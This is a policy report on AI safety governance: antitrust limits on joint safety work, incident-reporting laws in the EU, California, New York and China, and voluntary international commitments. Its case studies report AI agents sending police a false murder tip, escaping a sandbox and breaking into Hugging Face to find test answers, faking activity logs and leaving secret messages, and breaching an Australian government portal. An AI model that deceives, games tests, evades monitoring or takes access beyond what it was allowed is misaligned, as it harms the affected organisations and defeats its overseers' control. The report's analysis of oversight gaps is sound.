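In their 2014 statement, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break competition law, because such information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. The same reasoning applies well to sharing information about jailbreaks. But the statement predates frontier models and does not cover findings about biological weapons or deceptive behaviour. In December 2024, the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

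To get a business review letter, companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The letter covers only what they described, and the Department can change its mind. Getting a letter can take months, by which time a finding about a model may be out of date. The US antitrust agencies can work faster, and in 2020 they promised to answer requests about pandemic projects within seven days.

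The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that exchange information about cyber threats, or defences against them, for cybersecurity purposes. It does not permit them to fix prices, divide markets or discuss future competitive plans. A jailbreak that gets a model to write attack code arguably counts as a cyber threat, but one that gets it to explain how to grow a pathogen probably does not, because no computer system is at risk. The Act is also unreliable protection because Congress keeps renewing it for short periods. It lapsed in October 2025 and came back into force that November, and Congress then extended it to 30 September 2026. A developer that wants to rely on it now would first need to confirm that Congress has renewed it again.

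The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers something closer to Amodei's waiver. If the government finds a threat to national defence, it can sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies, which gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits over what they do under the agreement. The attorney general must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would work, and officials supervise the meetings. The government used this power during the pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. The Act could perhaps cover an agreement to delay releasing models, but only if the administration wanted the delay.

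Less formal government support is not enough. In 1940, the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials had known about it and tacitly approved. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Those are fairly safe subjects, but the president's signature would not protect a side agreement about release dates.

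In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing options leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Miller is probably right about sharing information about flaws and designing tests, but the options for agreeing on a delay are much more limited.

*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July to give an antitrust exemption to AI companies that share threat information. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had also tried to add an exemption to defence legislation. An American exemption would not bind the European Commission, so developers that sell in Europe would still need to comply with Article 101.

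### The case against an exemption

In November 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement between AI companies to slow down or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most of the answers in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that agency guidance would be useful instead. Because the question was about slowing or coordinating releases, the answers are weaker evidence about a narrow exemption for sharing information about flaws.

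One expert warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that hurt competition, as the steel pipe makers did. Rivals who meet regularly to discuss safety can easily move on to prices or launch dates. Supporters of an exemption can reply that a statute can exclude those subjects, as the 2015 Act does, and require an official to attend and keep minutes. Such conditions work better for written warnings about flaws than for talks about delay, which have to cover launch dates.

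Another objection is that an exemption would entrench the largest companies. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson's personal opinion that companies asking for both regulations and an exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". The Trump administration has called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The request Law360 describes is for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, not the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the commercial race that its chief executive wants to slow.

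This objection is weak against sharing information about flaws, which doesn't stop anyone from entering the market and would help small developers too if they could join. It is much stronger against a slowdown. If every developer slowed down equally, the leaders would keep their lead. If only the leaders slowed down, others could catch up, which would be better for competition but might give less careful companies the most dangerous capabilities.

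Some critics think an exemption is the wrong tool. One of the Chamber's experts argued that the big developers have already shown that their incentives do not lead them to prevent serious harm, so governments should regulate them in advance. Amodei has since moved some way in this direction. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and listed steps that Anthropic was taking alone. If Congress imposed the same duties on every developer, they would not need to agree on them with each other. They could lobby for that law together, because American courts protect joint appeals to the government, including those by companies that hope to profit from the result.

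## When must a developer tell a government that something has gone wrong?

Reporting serious incidents is one of the first duties that lawmakers have imposed on all large AI developers. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, but the EU, California and New York have passed reporting laws for frontier models, and China has a general rule on cybersecurity incidents that can apply to these models. Most of these duties begin only after someone has suffered serious harm. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into or misused other organisations' systems several times, but it is hard to find a case that any of these laws clearly required the developer to report.

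### What the laws require

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | China's cybersecurity incident measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since 1 November 2025 |
| What counts as an incident | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Much the same as in California | Harm to networks or data, above set levels of severity |
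| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models | Whoever operates the network |
| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The provincial cyberspace authority, or a sector regulator and the police for critical infrastructure |
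| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure |
| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets | No access through public records requests | Similar to California | Officials must protect trade secrets and personal data |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Fines under the Cybersecurity Law, with heavier punishment for concealment that causes serious harm |

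The EU's AI Act requires developers of models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Because "without undue delay" is vague, a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines. A company that has signed the Code has two days to send a first report if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Meta has not, but the Act still requires it to report serious incidents. The Act largely exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and several of the incidents of 2026 involved unreleased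 models.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An analysis for the California Assembly lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gets into, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a person dies or is hurt as a result
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
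- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour

Deception is the only category that does not require someone to be harmed, but the deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

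Members of the public can also report incidents through a confidential portal run by Cal OES, the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review every report from a developer and, from 2027, send the governor and legislature a yearly summary that does not name the companies, according to the law's text on the legal database Counsel Stack. CalMatters (2025) reported that officials may black out whatever the companies call trade secrets before sharing any original reports with legislators. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the penalty applies to large developers, so a small one must report but risks little if it doesn't. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour after a report.

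New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it to resemble California's law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state to enact incident reporting for frontier models.

China's measures require anyone who runs a network there to report incidents above set levels, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal data or direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The deadlines are very short because a company can usually tell within hours that its own network is down. A Chinese developer whose model crashed the developer's own servers would have to report quickly. If the model crashed another company's servers, the duty to report would fall mainly on that company, which might not know that an AI model was responsible.

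### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, an automated test at Anthropic had its Claude Haiku 4.5 model visit random web pages, invent example tasks and perform them. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model submitted a tip, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited filling in forms.

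The police website marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police first heard of it from Anthropic on a Wednesday (7 October). Two days later, Anthropic published a report on this and other unintended actions by its models. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and put it at two months, but it was closer to three, because Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police.

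None of the four sets of rules required Anthropic to report the tip. It was not a critical safety incident under California's SB 53, because nobody died or was hurt and the model deceived the police rather than its developer. SB 53 may not apply to Haiku 4.5 at all, since it is a small model that may fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California encourages reports about such models but does not require them. New York's law was not yet in force. The tip went to a spam folder, which is not serious harm under the EU's definition, and it did not affect any network in China.

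Other actions in Anthropic's report come closer to the EU's threshold. Its models exploited software flaws on outside servers and bypassed restrictions to reach data available only for a fee. If one of these was a serious cybersecurity breach, and the model posed systemic risk, Anthropic would have five days to report it under the Code. The Act does not specify whether model providers must report incidents that happen outside the EU.

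Suppose instead that the police had believed the tip and raided the wrong house, and someone had been injured. If the laws had all been in force and covered Haiku 4.5, Anthropic would probably have had to report. Counting from 28 September, the deadline would have been 1 October in New York and 13 October in California and the EU, or 8 October in the EU if the person had died. Anthropic was fast enough for every deadline except New York's, but it would also have needed to notify the right authority, not just the police.

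A stricter reporting deadline would have made little difference, because Anthropic took so long to find the tip. Under all of these laws, the deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that rarely checks its logs gets more time. The EU's Code calls for companies to have methods for identifying serious incidents, but it doesn't specify how quickly they should identify them. A rule requiring developers to review the logs of any test with live internet access within, say, a week would have cut this delay much more than a shorter reporting deadline.

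### How serious should an incident have to be?

The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was a much harder test of California's law. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack with their safety filters switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the only internal service that could fetch software from outside, and moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to their test.

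At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's emergency office said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so deception is the only category that might apply. KQED writes that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but this is debatable, because the exclusion is for tests designed to make a model deceive its developer and OpenAI was testing hacking. After the hearing, METR, a non-profit that studies AI risks, reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The official may not have known about the logs. Faking them looks like an attempt to subvert monitoring, though California could still decide that it did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

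Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given developers 72 hours to report an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for example because a model acted autonomously without a user's request. New York's legislature passed a similar definition before the rewrite. Under either text, OpenAI would have had to decide whether 700 agents attacking another company increased the risk of critical harm, and it would have been difficult to argue that they did not.

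The main argument for a broader duty is that governments otherwise learn only what companies choose to tell them. KQED points out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington can say how often models have escaped without the company reporting it. California cannot infer much from a lack of reports either. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

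The Frontier Model Forum has reason to worry that a broad reporting duty would bury the serious reports. OpenAI's review of its models' past behaviour covered billions of runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If one run in a million contained something odd, a duty to report every oddity would produce thousands of reports from a single company. But the Forum's alternative, voluntary sharing of precursors, does not ensure that any government hears about them. According to its slides, the Forum has no role in mandatory reporting.

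A law can define a reportable incident precisely without requiring that someone was hurt. For example, it could require a report whenever a model gains access to another organisation's computer system without permission. Companies could apply that test fairly consistently, and it would cover both the attack on Hugging Face and the incidents in which Anthropic's models exploited flaws on outside servers. It would not cover the false murder tip, because anyone may use the police's form. A separate category for false statements to public authorities would cover the tip, but each added category gives officials more reports to read.

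In aviation, precursors and accidents are reported to different bodies. American aircraft operators must report accidents and certain serious incidents to the National Transportation Safety Board. Pilots and others can report near misses voluntarily to a confidential system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator also generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days. NASA's system receives around 100,000 reports a year without overwhelming the accident investigators. California has a partial equivalent for AI. Large developers must send the state's emergency office regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could include precursors, but the law does not require developers to list them.

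Opinion in California has shifted towards stronger rules since the summer. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI now wants the state to toughen a law the company once opposed. In September, Newsom ordered agencies to develop new safety rules that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) also wants California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and includes how to sort the reports among the choices that will affect how well the law works.

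### Making reports comparable

Reports to two governments about the same incident may have little in common. California's form has to cover only four things: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It doesn't have to cover who was affected or in which country.

In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, to make reports easier to compare. The framework has 29 fields, seven of them compulsory for anyone who uses it. The 29 fields cover the incident, the harm, the people affected, the economic sector, the data, the model, and the task the system was performing. Like Longpre and colleagues, the OECD distinguishes incidents from hazards, which have not yet caused harm.

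For the false murder tip, a report in this format could give the date as 18 July, the sector as law enforcement, and the task as filling in web forms. It could list the police and the victim's family as the people affected. Because the spam filter stopped the tip, someone would have to judge whether it was an incident or only a hazard. If many countries used the same fields, an analyst could search for every case where an agent submitted false information to a public body, even if their laws set different reporting thresholds.

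The OECD's framework is voluntary and sets no deadline or penalty. It could still influence the law, because the European Commission's 2025 draft guidance on reporting incidents with high-risk AI systems is meant to be consistent with the OECD's work.

Under the Hiroshima Process, the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. Since February 2025, the OECD has invited companies to answer a standard set of questions about how they follow the code, including how they manage and report incidents. About 20 organisations published answers in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Readers can compare the procedures the companies describe, but the answers do not show whether a company followed them in a particular incident or how quickly it warned affected organisations.

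### When the affected organisation is abroad

An OpenAI model broke into an Australian government system in June 2026, and Australia did not hear about it for almost three months. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) admits that its models accessed several Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation, and apologises for the company's response. Information Age pieced together most of this timeline from documents tabled in Australia's parliament:

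- **19 June:** An internal agent without the usual safeguards, which OpenAI had asked to research medical spending, hacks into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieves public and non-public data.
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the break-in.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public.
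- **11 September:** Agency staff notice the email almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** The agency confirms that the portal has a security flaw.
- **19 September:** The news reaches the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute, nine days after the email.
- **23 September:** The prime minister announces the breach.

In its email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed patients' records. According to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026), the company had waited in August because it wanted to give Australia a full account, but it later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines are often too short for a thorough analysis. Lawmakers can avoid that problem by asking for a brief warning first and the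 details later. The EU's Code works this way, and California lets developers amend their reports.

California's law probably did not require a report, because nobody was hurt. If it had, the deadline would have been 27 August at the latest, two weeks before OpenAI emailed Australia, but OpenAI would have sent the report to California's emergency office. The law allows but does not require the state to pass reports to its own legislature, governor and agencies and to the federal government, and it does not mention foreign governments.

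Australian law did not fill the gap, because its data breach rules require the organisation that holds the personal data to report a breach, not whoever broke in. Services Australia did not know about the breach, so it could not report it, and OpenAI found no sign that personal data was involved. Australia's government plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. To prevent a repeat, that law would need to apply to foreign developers whose models affect Australian systems, and give them a staffed contact point instead of a public inbox.

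Without a legal threshold, OpenAI applied its own. Smalley and Greig report that the incidents also affected a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and Victoria's health department. OpenAI decided that a fourth case, at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, was not serious enough to disclose because it "seemed consistent with public access". However, Information Age reports that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before it turned to Medicare. Australian officials might well have wanted to know about the failed attempt, especially since the agent succeeded elsewhere soon afterwards.

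Governments that receive a report about an AI incident have no general duty to pass it to other governments, though the EU has exceptions among its own members. Under the AI Act, national authorities must immediately tell the European Commission about serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. Under the EU's cybersecurity directive, a member state that learns of a significant incident must inform the other member states it affects. Neither rule requires members to warn countries outside the EU, such as Australia. The Paris Call of November 2026 includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents but creates no legal duty. The United States and China have agreed to set up an incident channel but have not said publicly which incidents it covers, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*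 (2026).

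## What have governments agreed to tell each other so far?

Governments have agreed to discuss the risks of advanced AI and to look for better ways to warn each other. Their international declarations so far are all voluntary, and none requires one government to report an AI incident to another. The signatories made firmer promises about publishing test results than about warning each other of incidents.

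The verb in an agreement usually shows how much a signatory has promised. A government that "commits" to sending a warning has promised to do so, even if no court can enforce it, while one that "recognises the value" of warnings has only expressed an opinion. Phrases like "where appropriate" weaken a promise because they let the signatory decide when it applies.

Australia heard about the Medicare break-in of June 2026 almost three months late, so a useful test is whether it would have heard sooner under any of these promises.

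### The Seoul commitments

At a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, explaining which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models from posing them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not prevent those risks.

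The companies also agreed to explain publicly how they were keeping these promises, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They said they should still give more detail to trusted parties, including their home governments, "as appropriate". An American company like OpenAI therefore has some reason to brief the US government on its safety methods, but it did not promise to tell the Australian government, or anyone else, about a particular break-in.

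Governments promised less than the companies did. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU said in Seoul that they would work towards shared thresholds for severe risks, but they did not agree on any at the February 2025 summit.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came out of a meeting that French president Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. About 50 leaders, executives and researchers took part, many by video. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) leaves out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but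 includes a tenth company, Sakana AI.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the meeting. Only three of the Frontier Model Forum's six members signed (Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI), all of them American companies.

The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. This is one of the firmest promises in the Call, but each signatory can decide what is sensitive and how long to wait before publishing. For example, a safety institute that finds a model can help someone make a pathogen might publish the model's overall score and withhold the questions and answers. Other governments would probably want the withheld part most, because they could use it to test models on sale in their own countries. The Call does not create a confidential way for them to get it.

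The signatories also agree to create a shared public repository. It "could" hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results, so no signatory has to contribute anything in particular. The Call does not specify who will run the repository or when it will open. A good repository would help countries without a safety institute, such as Sierra Leone, more than Britain, which has one of the best.

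Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, but don't specify to whom or by when. They also commit to supporting independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way that is "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already lets a safety institute test its models before release can therefore continue doing so, but a developer that allows no outside testing can also continue as it is if it argues that secrecy is its existing practice.

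The promise on shutdown mechanisms is stronger. Developers commit to having a way to shut down model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. A promise limited to products on sale would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face or the Medicare break-in. But that wording excludes copies that other people run on their own computers, and Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs both release models that anyone can download. The developers also did not agree to tell anyone when they use a shutdown mechanism, although an emergency shutdown would be a good sign that other companies should check their own models.

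In the part on incidents, policymakers, researchers and developers "are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". Macron announced that everyone had made commitments on his three priorities, including better sharing of alerts about serious incidents. However, the sentence on what they would share is much weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements so that they can classify incidents in the same way and share timely information about them. They also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but have not agreed to set one up.

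If they did share information, it would include serious cyber incidents, serious "AI control incidents" and other "material precursor signals of serious harm". It could pass between companies, between governments, or between the two. The Call does not define an AI control incident, but the term presumably covers cases where a model breaks into a system without its operator's permission. A reporting system built on this list could catch many more warning signs than California's law does.

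Agreeing on how to classify incidents may be just as useful as an alert system. If Canada used the EU's definition of a reportable incident and Japan used California's, an event that Canada considered urgent might seem routine to Japan. The OECD's common reporting fields do not define how serious an incident has to be before one government should warn another.

The Call would not have guaranteed Australia an earlier warning about Medicare. OpenAI has signed it, and the break-in looks like an AI control incident. But the Call uses the word "timely" instead of setting deadlines like those in the EU's Code of Practice, so OpenAI could still have waited until it had a full account. Australia has also not signed the Call.

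The governments' clearest promise is on whistleblowers. They "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation, if they have reasonable grounds. The EU's AI Office has run such a channel since November 2025, so France, Finland and the Netherlands may not need to do much. The other signatories might need new offices or laws, but again there is no deadline. Most employees of OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United States, where none of the nine governments can stop an employer from firing them. The Call leaves open whether someone in San Francisco could use a French or Japanese channel.

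Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety non-profit, argues that the Call lacks enforcement power. The text supports that criticism, since it sets no penalties, deadlines or shared limits on risk, and gives nobody the job of checking whether signatories keep their promises. Developers do commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards, but only those that national authorities have set or recognised, and many countries have none for frontier models.

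Voluntary promises can change what companies do. Most of the largest American developers published safety frameworks by about the deadline in the Seoul commitments, which were also voluntary. But the companies in Seoul had promised a particular document by a particular date, so anyone could see who had failed to deliver. The Paris Call would be easier to defend if its signatories had promised something as specific, such as publishing a common incident scale by June 2027.

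### The United States and China

The United States and China, which host most of the leading AI developers, have held their own talks on AI. They held one round in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, and took the subject up again in 2026 as part of their trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the two sides held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultations during the eighth round, in the United States in September. According to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the two countries to agree on the main risks, such as agents that get out of control.

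Attaching AI to the trade talks has the advantage that senior officials already meet regularly. But a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt the safety talks, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi told President Trump the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. The White House published the results late on 25 September, and China published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

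| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use it, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but the Chinese text does not use it. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. By that definition, a channel for "SI incidents" would cover nothing that has happened so far. But the Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, so the two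 governments probably mean the same thing. Still, a single definition would help officials who have to decide quickly whether an event belongs on the channel.

The two versions also differ slightly on timing. China's puts the next exchange in November, while the American version would also have allowed October.

The two governments agreed to exchange views and to set up a channel, but neither promised to send the other a warning. A country could keep both commitments without ever reporting an incident. The governments have not said which incidents the channel covers or what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz notes. A working channel would need rules on both, and people to answer it.

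ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The memorandum is separate from the AI safety agreement, but it might matter if an AI incident involved weapons.

### What happened in November

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was more specific than the September texts, which mention only views on risks and benefits, but it was an expectation and not an agreement. He also said that Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue.

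Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying both that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Only the second wording would allow an autonomous drone to choose a minor target.

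Xi and Biden agreed in November 2024 that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so either version would extend an existing principle. But the Trump-Xi agreement limits what each country may do and does not require them to tell each other anything. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

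Trump also told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). The two governments have not released any rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that on the day of the meeting, Trump had rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety. Trump may find rules between two countries more acceptable than global ones.

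The dialogue does not appear to have held a separate session in November. Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published five days after the summit, still described the next round as due that month and mentioned no result. The two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. If so, the exchange produced a principle about military decisions, but there is no public sign that the governments shared testing methods or that the incident channel is working. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

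The agreement would not have helped Australia even if the channel had been running in June, because neither country had promised to warn anyone else.

### Calls for a global framework

Other governments have asked for something broader. On 21 September, the office of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", backed by the leaders of more than 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that the leaders want more openness from companies, safety tests before release, independent evaluations and closer international cooperation. They also propose examining whether to create an international oversight mechanism, which could set common standards and help countries share information about incidents.

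Australia signed the September call, but the call would not have produced a faster warning about Medicare either. Its signatories called on governments to consider a mechanism for sharing information but did not commit to sharing any in the meantime. The United States, where OpenAI is based, did not sign it.

The September call and the Paris Call share only some of their backers. Canada, Finland and the Netherlands back both. Germany, Spain, Ireland, Denmark, Australia and South Africa joined the September call but are not on the Paris list. France, Britain and Japan signed in Paris but had not joined the September call at its launch. The two groups could probably work together, since the Paris text cites the September call as groundwork, but for now an incident affecting Germany and France would involve two governments that have signed different texts.

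The Paris Call also cites the UN Security Council's 23 September meeting on AI as groundwork. The Council is one of the few bodies that could require every country to report, because its resolutions can bind all UN members. But a discussion does not bind anyone, and the United States and China can each veto a resolution.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on 23 November for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading. In August 2025, the General Assembly created two bodies that could help, a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue's 2027 meeting in New York falls before Guterres's deadline. The panel reviews research and the Dialogue is a forum for governments,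 but neither collects incident reports.

Trump's opposition to global regulation makes a framework with binding duties unlikely by November 2027. A narrower agreement to exchange incident reports might have a better chance, because the United States has accepted the idea of an incident channel with China.

### Who has promised to tell whom

| Text | Who would tell whom | What | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
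| Seoul commitments | Companies to the public | How they manage severe risks | Promised, with exceptions for safety and trade secrets |
| Seoul commitments | Companies to trusted parties, including home governments | More detail on the same subject | "As appropriate" |
| Paris Call | Signatories to the public | Non-sensitive evaluation findings | Agreed, with no deadline |
| Paris Call | Developers to unnamed recipients | Capabilities, limitations and known risks | Promised, with no deadline |
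| Paris Call | Companies and governments to each other | Serious cyber and AI control incidents, and precursors | General commitment to sharing; the signatories only "recognize the value" of the specific steps |
| Paris Call | Whistleblowers to governments | Concerns about systemic risks | Governments promise a channel; nobody has to use it |
| US-China dialogue | Each government to the other | Views on risks and benefits | Agreed, with an exchange due in November |
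| US-China channel | Each government to the other | Undefined "incidents" | Agreed to set up; no promise to report anything |
| September call | Governments to each other | Information about incidents | Proposal to examine a mechanism |
| Guterres's framework | Undecided | Undecided | Request |

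## What would an alert line between rival states have to specify?

Besides a connection, an alert line between rival states needs rules, agreed in advance, on which incidents to report, how soon and to whom, and on what the other side will do with the information. Without these rules, officials will have to improvise in an emergency, perhaps with only minutes to decide whether they are under attack.

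The United States and China have agreed to set up an incident channel but have said little about how it will work. Three older systems show how they could fill in the details. The Washington-Moscow hotline of 1963 linked two nuclear rivals. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted after the Chernobyl disaster, lets countries send warnings through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The International Health Regulations, revised in 2005, require governments to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about dangerous outbreaks.

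| Part | 1963 hotline | 1986 convention | Health regulations | US-China channel, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "Time of emergency" | An accident whose radiation may cross a border and endanger another country | "Yes" to at least two of four questions | Serious incidents that could affect national security |
| Sender and receiver | Heads of government | Official contact points, directly or through the IAEA | A national office and the WHO | The two governments |
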